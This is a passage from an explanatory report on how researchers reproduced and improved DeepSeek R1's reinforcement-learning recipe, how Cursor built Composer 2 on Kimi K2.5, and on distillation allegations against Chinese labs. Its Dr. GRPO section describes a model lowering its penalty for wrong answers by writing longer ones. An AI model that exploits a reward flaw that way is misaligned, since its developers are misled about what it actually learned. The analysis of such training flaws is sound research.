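DeepSeek's report was not enough to reproduce its results. When the DAPO team first trained Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO, the model scored 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model. The team noted that other groups had run into similar trouble and suggested that DeepSeek might have left out critical details.

The team closed the gap with a series of changes, adding each one to those before it:

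| Change | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers that run out of space, instead of punishing them | 36% |
| Raise the upper limit on changes in probability | 38% |
| Penalise very long answers gradually | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight, whatever the length of its answer | 42% |
| Replace questions on which all answers are correct or all are wrong | 50% |

The last change added the most points, but its effect might have been different if the team had made it first. As the model improves, it answers more questions correctly every time. The advantages for those questions are all zero, so they stop contributing to its training. With this change, DAPO keeps generating answers until it has a full batch of questions that each have both right and wrong answers.

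DAPO reached 50% in half the steps that DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run took to reach 47%. The steps are comparable because both runs used 512 answers per weight update. But DAPO also generates answers that it discards, so it may have saved less than half of the computing time.

Raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 solved another problem. Under the usual limit, likely tokens can become near-certain while unlikely ones barely gain probability, so the model soon writes almost identical answers and training has nothing to compare. DeepSeek had apparently found the same problem, because the later edition of *DeepSeek-R1* reports a much looser limit of 10. Groups that started from the usual value in early 2025 had to discover on their own that it was too strict.

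Dr. GRPO addresses a bias in many versions of GRPO, which average over tokens and so divide an answer's advantage by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 is penalized 0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long, so the model can reduce the penalty for being wrong by writing more. DeepSeek presented R1-Zero's growing answers as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer, but some growth of this kind may come from the averaging. DeepSeek's published equation treats each answer as a whole, so it doesn't show whether R1-Zero's training had this bias.

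DAPO also changed this averaging, as did *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied R1-Zero's recipe to a range of open base models. By the end of March 2025, three research groups had dealt with the flaw. Because DeepSeek had published its method, its competitors gained improvements that DeepSeek hadn't supplied, and DeepSeek could use them too. These fixes have become a standard starting point. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization*, from June 2026, still reviews GRPO and a 2025 successor, apparently DAPO, as the representative methods.

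### Gains from random rewards

Many of these results became harder to interpret later in 2025, when researchers found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, notes that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a test newer than the model.

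The Hong Kong group had used the same base model and reported a gain of 24.8 points on MATH. The two experiments had different settings, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a gain of that size on that base model is weak evidence that the model learned to reason from the rewards.

Random rewards push each answer up about as often as down, so it isn't obvious how they could help. One explanation is that the limit on changes in probability upsets this balance. Once an unlikely token has become 1.2 times as likely, training stops pushing it up but can still push it down. A token that already has a 90% chance can't become 1.2 times as likely, so it never reaches the limit. Over many rounds, this favours whatever the model already tended to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing computer code, which may help it with mathematics, so strengthening this habit could raise its score.

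Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test that couldn't have been in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make the model retrieve a stored answer instead of working the problem out.

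A third group of researchers attributes the gains mainly to the strength of the starting model. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything. They also found gains on some models outside the Qwen family, which can't be explained by Qwen having memorised test questions. Prompt wording may matter too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to it, and that one of the experiments left out the usual instruction to put the answer in a box. If a model scores low at first because it formats its answers badly, almost any training that fixes the format will look like an improvement in mathematics.

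*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open as of October 2026, because the experiments differ in their prompts, limits and models. There is more agreement that a replication needs more than one family of models, a test published after the base model, and a comparison run with random rewards. Several of the fastest replications of R1 relied on Qwen models and older tests.

Memorised answers are less likely to explain R1's own scores. DeepSeek removed from the base model's training data about six million mathematics texts that overlapped with test questions, and R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics competition held after the data's cutoff date. DeepSeek admits that its filter could miss reworded questions from older tests.

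### Does the training add abilities?

The random-reward experiments are part of a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. If a base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, training it to succeed every time is very useful, but the model in some sense already had the ability.

GRPO's design supports the second view. The model learns nothing from a problem unless at least one answer in the group is correct. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a group of 16 answers will include a correct one about 15% of the time, so the model can occasionally learn from that problem. If it has no chance, it can't learn from the problem directly, but it might still learn to solve it by combining skills from easier ones.

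Researchers usually test whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new skills by giving its base model many attempts at each problem. In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt, but that the base models solved more of the problems when both had many. A month later, researchers at NVIDIA responded by training a small model for longer and on more varied tasks. It learned to solve some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. Both results could be right, since short training on mathematics may only make existing skills more reliable, while longer training extends them.

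Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek also give much of the credit to the base model. They conclude that such models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power can unlock it. In the later edition of their preprint, they acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3-Base had seen a good deal of reasoning text before the reinforcement learning began. The claim that R1-Zero learned to reason without human examples is therefore true of the reinforcement learning but not of the base model's earlier training.

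*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure how much ability lies dormant in a model. When the researchers trained two versions of a starting model on identical answers and identical random rewards, the versions changed by different amounts. They also trained an OLMo-2 model on prompts made of random tokens, and the outcome depended sharply on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Since the rewards contained no information about correct answers, any improvement must have drawn on abilities the model already had. The results show that dormant ability exists and can be large, but they don't show that informative rewards add nothing.

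As of late 2026, nobody has settled how much of a large model's improvement from training is new ability. If a training method mainly brings out what a base model can already do, a competitor with a weak base model will gain little from it, and a lab can publish the method while keeping much of its advantage.

### Would others have found it anyway?

By the time R1 came out, researchers outside DeepSeek had most of what they needed to reproduce it. GRPO had been public since 2024, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to a 2024 paper. OpenAI's o1-preview had shown in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length could work. DeepSeek had also given competitors some warning, since that November it released R1-Lite-Preview, an earlier reasoning model built on a smaller base, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

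Two other Chinese companies released reasoning models before R1. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024. In DeepSeek's tests, it scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, three points more than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning. Alibaba could therefore already build a good reasoning model, though it may not have used the same method as DeepSeek. The speech technology company iFlytek launched its own reasoning model on 15 January 2025.

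Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, announced on the same day as R1, is the best evidence of parallel discovery. Moonshot used a fairly simple form of reinforcement learning and reported 77.5% on AIME and 96.2% on MATH, compared with R1's 79.8% and 97.3%. Even without R1, researchers would have learned that day that the approach worked, although fewer might have noticed or believed it because Moonshot did not release the weights.

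R1 probably saved the leading labs little time on the basic idea, but academic researchers had more to gain. Less than two weeks before R1, Microsoft's rStar-Math had achieved results similar to the Hong Kong group's, but with more than 50 times as much data and a more complicated system. DeepSeek showed that a very large model could learn from simple right-or-wrong rewards, which gave academics good reason to try that approach first. Given how close Moonshot was, R1 probably saved weeks or months.

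The release saved researchers less of the work that came after the idea. The DAPO team still had to find out why plain GRPO fell short, and the algorithm's length bias would have needed fixing no matter who had made it popular. DeepSeek later supplied some of the missing settings, after researchers had spent months working around them. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "showed its hand", which let others verify and improve its algorithms. Researchers got the full benefit of that openness only with the September version.

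The number of follow-on papers doesn't show how much R1 sped up research. R1 drew many people to the subject and had 10.9 million downloads on Hugging Face by September 2025, but some of the researchers who wrote about it would otherwise have studied QwQ or Kimi k1.5. A better test would compare how R1 changed the plans of groups that were already working on reasoning before January 2025. The five-day replication in Hong Kong would be a good place to start, since work already under way would explain its speed as well as a sudden response would.

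Open-weight base models may have mattered as much as R1. Mercer and colleagues mention researchers who had tried similar training two years earlier with much poorer results, apparently because the base models weren't good enough. By 2025, academics could download Qwen2.5, which was strong enough to improve quickly and small enough to train on a few chips. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 16.7% on AIME, far below o1, but it was more useful for these experiments than R1, which has 671 billion parameters and which few universities could afford to train.

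## What do rival labs build from released weights and designs?

Academic groups mostly used small open-weight models to study how training produces reasoning. A company with more computing power can turn a large one into a product or copy parts of its design into its own model. An open-weight release can therefore spread the ability to make the next model, as well as the use and design of the finished one.

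Rivals can use a model as soon as they have downloaded it, but they get only part of the design. The files show the size and arrangement of the model's layers, not why the developer chose them or what it tried before. Making a better model requires chips, training data and experienced staff, which a download doesn't include. Cursor, the American maker of a popular programming tool, for example, started with another lab's weights and ended up training a model from scratch.

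### Why Cursor started from a Kimi model

In March 2026, Cursor launched Composer 2, a programming model built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot had released shortly before. Cursor's announcement didn't mention Kimi K2.5. Cursor depends on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also compete with it. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) calls having its own model a strategic necessity for Cursor, because both suppliers sell cheap flat-rate plans that leave it little freedom to set prices.

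The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists three candidates for the base model, all of them Chinese: K2.5, Z.ai's GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. VentureBeat attributes this to the weakness of the Western alternatives at the time. Meta's Llama 4 had disappointed, Google's Gemma 3 stopped at 27 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used only 5.1 billion parameters for each token, compared with 32 billion for K2.5.

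Cursor compared the candidates on three tests of its own. K2.5 did best on questions about programming libraries, answering 83.2% correctly, against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek's model was better at the other two tasks, tracking a file through many edits and predicting the text of Cursor's private code. Cursor chose K2.5 because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on the company's systems.

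Cursor ignored the candidate models' scores on coding-agent benchmarks because its own training would change those abilities drastically. Developers advertise parity on these benchmarks, but a company that plans a lot of further training may care more about how much knowledge the model contains and how much it costs to run.

### What the further training added

Cursor first continued K2.5's pretraining on a large collection of text, mostly code. To check this was worthwhile, it ran a smaller experiment on Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It gave copies of that model three different amounts of extra pretraining, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned more reward.

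Cursor then trained the large model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, in copies of the environment that its customers use. The model also learned to summarise its progress in about 1,000 tokens when it nears the limit of the text it can handle at once, and then continue working. Training rewarded the summaries along with the rest of the attempt, so the model learned which details to keep. According to VentureBeat, Cursor found that this halved the errors caused by lost context, compared with giving the model a carefully written instruction to summarise.

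These are the results that Cursor published:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figures | – | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

The gain was largest on CursorBench, a private test that Cursor built from its own engineers' work. Its tasks involve a median of 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of the public test SWE-bench. But Composer 2 had trained with the same tools that CursorBench uses, which probably explains some of the 25-point gain. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored less than a point above Moonshot's own figure for K2.5. Further training therefore brought the model close to the best closed models in Cursor's own environment, but there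 is much less evidence that it improved the model generally.

The results also bear on the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. Cursor found that training raised both the average score and the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed. If training had only made existing skills more reliable, the chance of at least one success should have risen little. A comparison with many more attempts might still favour the base model.

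Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model went into the base, Moonshot's K2.5, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). On that estimate, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot used to train K2.5. The one-quarter figure understates how much Cursor saved by downloading K2.5, because Moonshot also paid for the experiments that led to it, and labs typically spend more on experiments than on final training runs.

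Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May. Cursor built it on the same K2.5 weights, although Moonshot had released K2.6 four weeks earlier. The Decoder reports that Cursor's additional training used 85% of the total compute, which would be nearly six times what Moonshot used to train the base model. A company that has done this much training on an older open-weight model has less reason to switch to a newer one, because it would have to repeat much of that work.

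### How the origin became known

Within hours of Composer 2's launch, a developer called Fynn sent Cursor's network traffic through a local program that displayed each request. One request contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, and it soon blocked it for Composer 2. Robinson confirmed the connection to Kimi the same day, and Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said it had been "a miss" not to mention Kimi from the start.

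Some observers asked whether Cursor had broken K2.5's licence, which requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), and said that Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

When Cursor released the first Composer model in October 2025, someone asked Cursor researcher Sasha Rush whether it was a fine-tuned version of an open-source model. Rush avoided the question, replying that Cursor's main focus was on reinforcement learning (Willison, 2025). Outsiders learned that Composer 2 was built on open weights through an oversight, so there are probably other commercial models like it that have not been identified.

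### From adapting a model to training one

Cursor soon reached the limits of what it could do with K2.5. In April 2026 it said that a shortage of computing power was holding its models back, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026). It also announced a partnership to train on Colossus, the data-centre complex of Elon Musk's AI business. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, at an implied value of $60 billion, and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November.

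Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the next model as significantly larger and trained from scratch, with ten times the total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports an increase of ten to twenty times and a size similar to that of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT models. Cursor got the chips it needed for this by joining a company that owned them.

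Moonshot's weights had still helped Cursor get there. They gave it a good product before it could have trained a comparable base model, and a reason to build a system for reinforcement learning on a model with a trillion parameters. Cursor expects its data, its training techniques and the extra chips to improve the new model. Cursor did gain some of the ability to make the next model, but through a year or so of very expensive practice. That experience now belongs to SpaceX, which develops the Grok models and competes with Moonshot.

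Some open-weight releases include training materials as well as weights. NVIDIA published Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, in March 2026 with training datasets and its recipe for reinforcement learning, according to VentureBeat. These materials make it easier for another lab to train a model that contains none of NVIDIA's weights.

### Borrowed designs

A lab that wants its own model can still copy the structure of someone else's. Composer 2 inherited a design called multi-head latent attention (MLA) from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Moonshot had taken it from DeepSeek. As a language model writes, it keeps two lists of numbers for every earlier token. The first, called a key, helps the model find the relevant tokens, and the second, called a value, holds the information it takes from them. These lists use a lot of memory when the text is long. MLA saves memory by storing a compressed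 version of both and expanding it when the model needs it.

Moonshot seems to have kept the exact sizes of DeepSeek's attention keys and values. To train on Moonshot's K2.5, Cursor helped write a fast attention routine for keys of 192 numbers and values of 128, which *Composer 2 Technical Report* calls the "DeepSeek shapes". Two labs might each think of compressing keys and values, but they would be unlikely to choose the same sizes by chance. The routine is now in a public code repository, where DeepSeek and Moonshot can use it too.

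Cursor also took several training methods and tools from other labs' publications:

| Component | Origin | Published | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, in modified form | DeepSeek | February 2024 | Judges each answer against others to the same question |
| Dr. GRPO's length correction | *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* | March 2025 | Stops long wrong answers from getting a lighter penalty |
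| DeepEP | DeepSeek | 2025 | Moves tokens quickly between the chips that hold a model's different experts |
| Router replay | Alibaba's Qwen team and others | 2025 | Makes the model use the same experts in training as it did when writing the answer |

Cursor adopted these methods with changes. Besides correcting for length, it stopped dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation. When every answer in a group is correct, that division can turn trivial differences in style into large rewards and penalties. Cursor also tested a method the DAPO team had tried, ignoring answers that run out of space, but dropped it after seeing no benefit.

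Cursor described its method in March 2026, so the length correction reached a commercial model within a year of publication. The delay may have been shorter, since Cursor could have used the correction in earlier Composer models. Training methods can spread this quickly because a lab can apply them to a model it already has. A lab usually can't adopt a new form of attention until it trains its next base model, since weights only work with the structure they were trained in.

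Designs can also spread without released weights. DeepSeek could have described MLA and GRPO in papers and kept its models private. But weights give rivals the model's exact dimensions and a working example to test, which makes a published design less risky to copy. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks sharing ideas with each other helps Chinese labs settle on common standards faster than American labs, where technical secrets spread mainly through private conversations.

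### What closed labs can borrow

Closed labs can read the same reports and download the same models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that labs with a lot of compute can copy from those with less, especially when the models are open, and that large labs still follow academic research. Large labs may gain more from a borrowed idea because they can test it on more hardware and use it in larger models.

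OpenAI had built o1 before DeepSeek released R1, so it already knew that reinforcement learning could produce a reasoning model. It may have learned more from R1 about how to train one with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and o1's about ten times as many, though it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. If even part of that difference is real, OpenAI would have had good reason to test DeepSeek's methods.

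Outsiders would struggle to tell whether OpenAI adopted any of them, because it doesn't publish the architecture or detailed training method of its best models. A model name in Cursor's network traffic revealed that it used K2.5, but a lab that reimplements an idea in its own code leaves no such trace. Even if a closed lab later described a method like DeepSeek's, it might have found the method independently, as Moonshot did when it developed its own reasoning model at the same time as DeepSeek was developing R1. The lack of documented borrowing by closed labs is therefore weak evidence that they borrow little.

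### Compute as a limit on catching up

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's April 2026 analysis considers whether labs with much less compute can compensate by inventing better methods, copying other labs' methods, or training on the outputs of other labs' models. Each approach helps a smaller lab catch up only if it helps that lab more than its richer competitors.

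Small labs have a reason to look for efficient methods because they are short of compute, and DeepSeek found several. But inventing methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test many ideas and check that the good ones still work in large models. Some of the best ideas save more compute as models get larger, which favours the labs that can afford large models.

Copying saves some of this work. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several labs followed o1 with similar models within months. Yet MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they still have to find out for themselves what works. Even a lab that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep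 improving theirs during that time. Epoch AI concludes that the smaller labs probably can't overcome a tenfold disadvantage.

The tenfold figure is a limited measure of the whole field because it leaves out Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which built several of the strongest open-weight models. It also covers overall spending, including the cost of serving customers. Florian Brand, a guest on Lambert's July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, notes that Chinese labs have fewer users, so they can use more of their chips for development. That advantage disappears when a model becomes popular, as Moonshot found when demand for K3 filled its servers within two days.

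Lambert had expected the gap between open and closed models to widen as training became more expensive, but by July he thought it was narrowing. He suspects Chinese labs get more from each dollar, perhaps because salaries and other costs are lower. A Moonshot engineer told him that it also helps to be catching up rather than leading. Both podcasters believe Chinese labs have gained a lot of compute by buying or renting chips despite export controls and by using Chinese-made chips, but neither gives figures.

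Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that rivals now copy each major advance about twice as fast as the one before. On their tests, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first dependable model for agent tasks. They base the trend on three advances and used different tests for each. They also measure the time taken to match the model that introduced each advance, and by then the leading labs had released better ones. Rivals can therefore copy advances faster and still remain behind the leading labs, as Epoch AI's argument about compute would predict.

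### The hardware needed to use a very large model

Compute also restricts what rivals can do with the weights themselves. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so six chips could barely hold Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights. A server with eight would have some memory left for the text the model is processing. Brand likewise says that loading K3 takes about one such server.

Retraining the whole model takes far more memory. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the weight at higher precision and the records the training algorithm keeps about it. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would need about 45 terabytes, or 156 B300 chips, plus memory for the training text. The same calculation gives 58 chips for Kimi K2.5. Developers can reduce these numbers by using algorithms that need less memory, or by training a small set of added weights and leaving the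 original ones unchanged, but few companies could do with K3 what Cursor did with K2.5.

Shortly before Moonshot published the K3 weights, Lambert said the model's size might delay its use by an extra month while companies adapted their software. Brand was more optimistic, because open-weight developers now give hosting companies the weights and the necessary code in advance. Seven providers offered K3 on the first day, so Brand was right about running the model. Fine-tuning it is a harder engineering problem, and Brand expected that to take some time.

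### Staff who change labs

Researchers carry knowledge between labs whether or not anyone publishes weights. They know which experiments failed and how to fix a training run that goes wrong, and technical reports leave out much of this. Epoch AI mentions researchers moving from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but also many moving the other way, to the labs with the most compute. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living.

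Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, according to Epoch AI, but those who return can have a large effect. *Chinese AI model rivals ChatGPT, jolting Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, completed his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019. Open-weight reasoning models did not exist then, so his training there did not draw on them.

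When staff move between labs, it is harder to tell how much of a lab's progress comes from an open-weight release. Two senior Cursor engineers had already left for xAI, Musk's AI company, before SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, according to *Cursor peut désormais contrôler votre ordinateur* (2026). They could take what they had learned from training on Kimi K2.5 to a competing lab, even if that lab never downloaded the model.

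## How much of the catching up comes from distillation?

Distillation lets a lab benefit from a competitor's spending on chips and experiments without repeating all of it. Anthropic, OpenAI and the American government say that Chinese labs have distilled closed models at very large scale, and some officials treat this as the main reason those labs have kept up. There is fairly good evidence that several Chinese labs collected outputs from closed models, but it is far less clear how much those outputs improved their own models.

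### How one model learns from another

Researchers call the model that supplies the outputs the teacher and the model that trains on them the student. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In the original form of distillation, the student tries to match all of these probabilities. If q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) is the student's, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) at each position in the text is

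−Σ q(v) log p(v),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A student that has only the teacher's text uses a simpler loss,

−log p(w),

where w is the token that the teacher actually wrote.

Suppose the next word could be "so", "therefore" or "wait". The teacher model gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the student model gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. The loss on the full probabilities is 1.20, and reducing it makes the student more likely to write "so" or "therefore" and less likely to write "wait". If the training data shows only that the teacher wrote "so", the loss is 0.69, and training makes "therefore" less likely even though the teacher gave it a 30% probability. Over many samples from the same point, the text loss would also average 1.20. Text therefore carries the same information with more noise, so the student needs more of it.

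A closed service sends its customers text but not the model's full list of probabilities for each possible next token, so rivals normally have to train on the text. Anyone with an open-weight model can compute these probabilities, but training another model to match them is awkward if the two models split text into different tokens. DeepSeek had R1's probabilities and still trained its smaller models on text alone. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on text, but it is now the usual one.

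A student learns much more from a reasoning trace than from an answer. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number below 1,000, so a student trained only on answers gets at most three digits per problem and none of the teacher's reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of problems from 2024 competitions. The student learns to predict each of those tokens, and each step is easier to predict from the steps before it than the answer is from the question. The student can then write out similar steps on new problems.

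Remarks such as "wait, let me check that" seem to have an especially large effect on a student model's training. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) found that students give this self-talk unusually low probabilities, so it adds more to the training loss. A token the student gave a 1% chance adds 4.6 to the loss, compared with 0.1 for a token it gave a 90% chance. The paper treats self-talk as containing almost no reasoning, but it may also teach students to check their work.

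### What DeepSeek's comparison shows

DeepSeek generated 800,000 examples with R1 and trained six open-weight models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. It used no reinforcement learning on the students, although it expected that this would have improved them substantially. These are its results, with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length, for comparison:

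| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | Codeforces rating (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 70.0% | 65.2% | 1,633 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 1,691 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 1,481 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 1,205 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 1,189 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 954 |
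| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 759 |

The smallest student model solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but scored much lower on the science questions, which need more factual knowledge. A competitor that looked only at the mathematics scores would overestimate how much of R1's ability the students had acquired.

On AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%, compared with 47.0% for the same base model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Its lead was also large on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (57.2% against 40.2%), but smaller on GPQA Diamond (62.1% against 55.0%) and MATH-500 (94.3% against 91.6%).

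The student was also much cheaper to train. The reinforcement learning ran for over 10,000 steps with 512 answers in each, so the model had to write more than five million answers. The student trained on 800,000 answers that had already been written. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that text would cost a follower $40,000.

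Distillation beat reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's comparison, but it doesn't always. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small and medium-sized models both ways on the same mathematics questions, and reinforcement learning produced the better model in almost every case. The most likely reason for the difference is the teacher. DeepSeek used a 671-billion-parameter model that was far better than anything the student could become by itself, while Javaheri and colleagues mostly used a teacher with 14 billion parameters. If so, distillation helps a lab that is far behind more than one that has nearly caught up.

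The best models in the Oxford-led study were trained with distillation first and reinforcement learning afterwards. Distillation raised the number of problems that a model could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably. This fits how GRPO learns from groups of answers to the same problem. If distillation raises the chance of solving a problem from 1% to 10%, the chance that a group of 16 answers includes a correct one to learn from rises from about 15% to 81%.

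A lab that distills a strong teacher model can skip part of the search for good reasoning, but it still has to build a base model and run reinforcement learning if it wants the best results. Javaheri and colleagues tested distillation combined with reinforcement learning only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, so the size of the benefit for a model like K3 is uncertain.

### The allegations and the replies

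OpenAI first publicly accused DeepSeek of distillation nine days after R1's release. A White House adviser said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, but Mercer and colleagues noted in February 2025 that no analysis or confirmation had followed. DeepSeek's researchers later rebutted the claim in the *Nature* version of their paper, according to Javaheri and colleagues.

One of DeepSeek's experiments also shows that a model can learn to reason without copying o1. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which can't have been trained on o1's output because Alibaba released it a month before o1-preview. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own tuned version. This makes DeepSeek's account of its method more believable, but it doesn't rule out that the company also used OpenAI's outputs somewhere in R1's training.

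The accusations became more detailed in February 2026. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs in spite of its restrictions, according to Just Security. In the same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of its terms:

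| Company | Exchanges | What the requests covered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

Anthropic said it had high confidence in who was responsible. It traced DeepSeek's requests to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the company was still training a model, and said MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of that version's release. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, which suggests that it found answers alone less useful.

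In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mainly Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). On 22 July, six days after Moonshot launched K3, he said the government had information that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop the model. He also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. If Moonshot did acquire those servers, the extra computing power could explain some of the progress he attributed to distillation.

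A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, because Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic had first released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3's launch. That is still too short a time to train a model of K3's size from scratch, so Fable can't explain most of K3's training. But it would be long enough for some late fine-tuning, especially if Moonshot could switch teacher models as quickly as Anthropic says MiniMax did. Xian's reply also doesn't rule out that Moonshot had used earlier versions of Claude.

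China's government has called the American companies' claims "groundless", according to the Los Angeles Times. Its embassy in Washington called the accusation over K3 "entirely unfounded", according to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*. Neither statement addresses the details Anthropic published.

Anthropic and US agencies made more accusations in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that seven Chinese labs were involved, including Xiaomi, and that Anthropic linked the largest campaign to Alibaba. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba,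 MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026)). According to CyberInsider, the agencies counted billions of tokens and millions of requests to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since late 2024.

### Collecting outputs and improving a model

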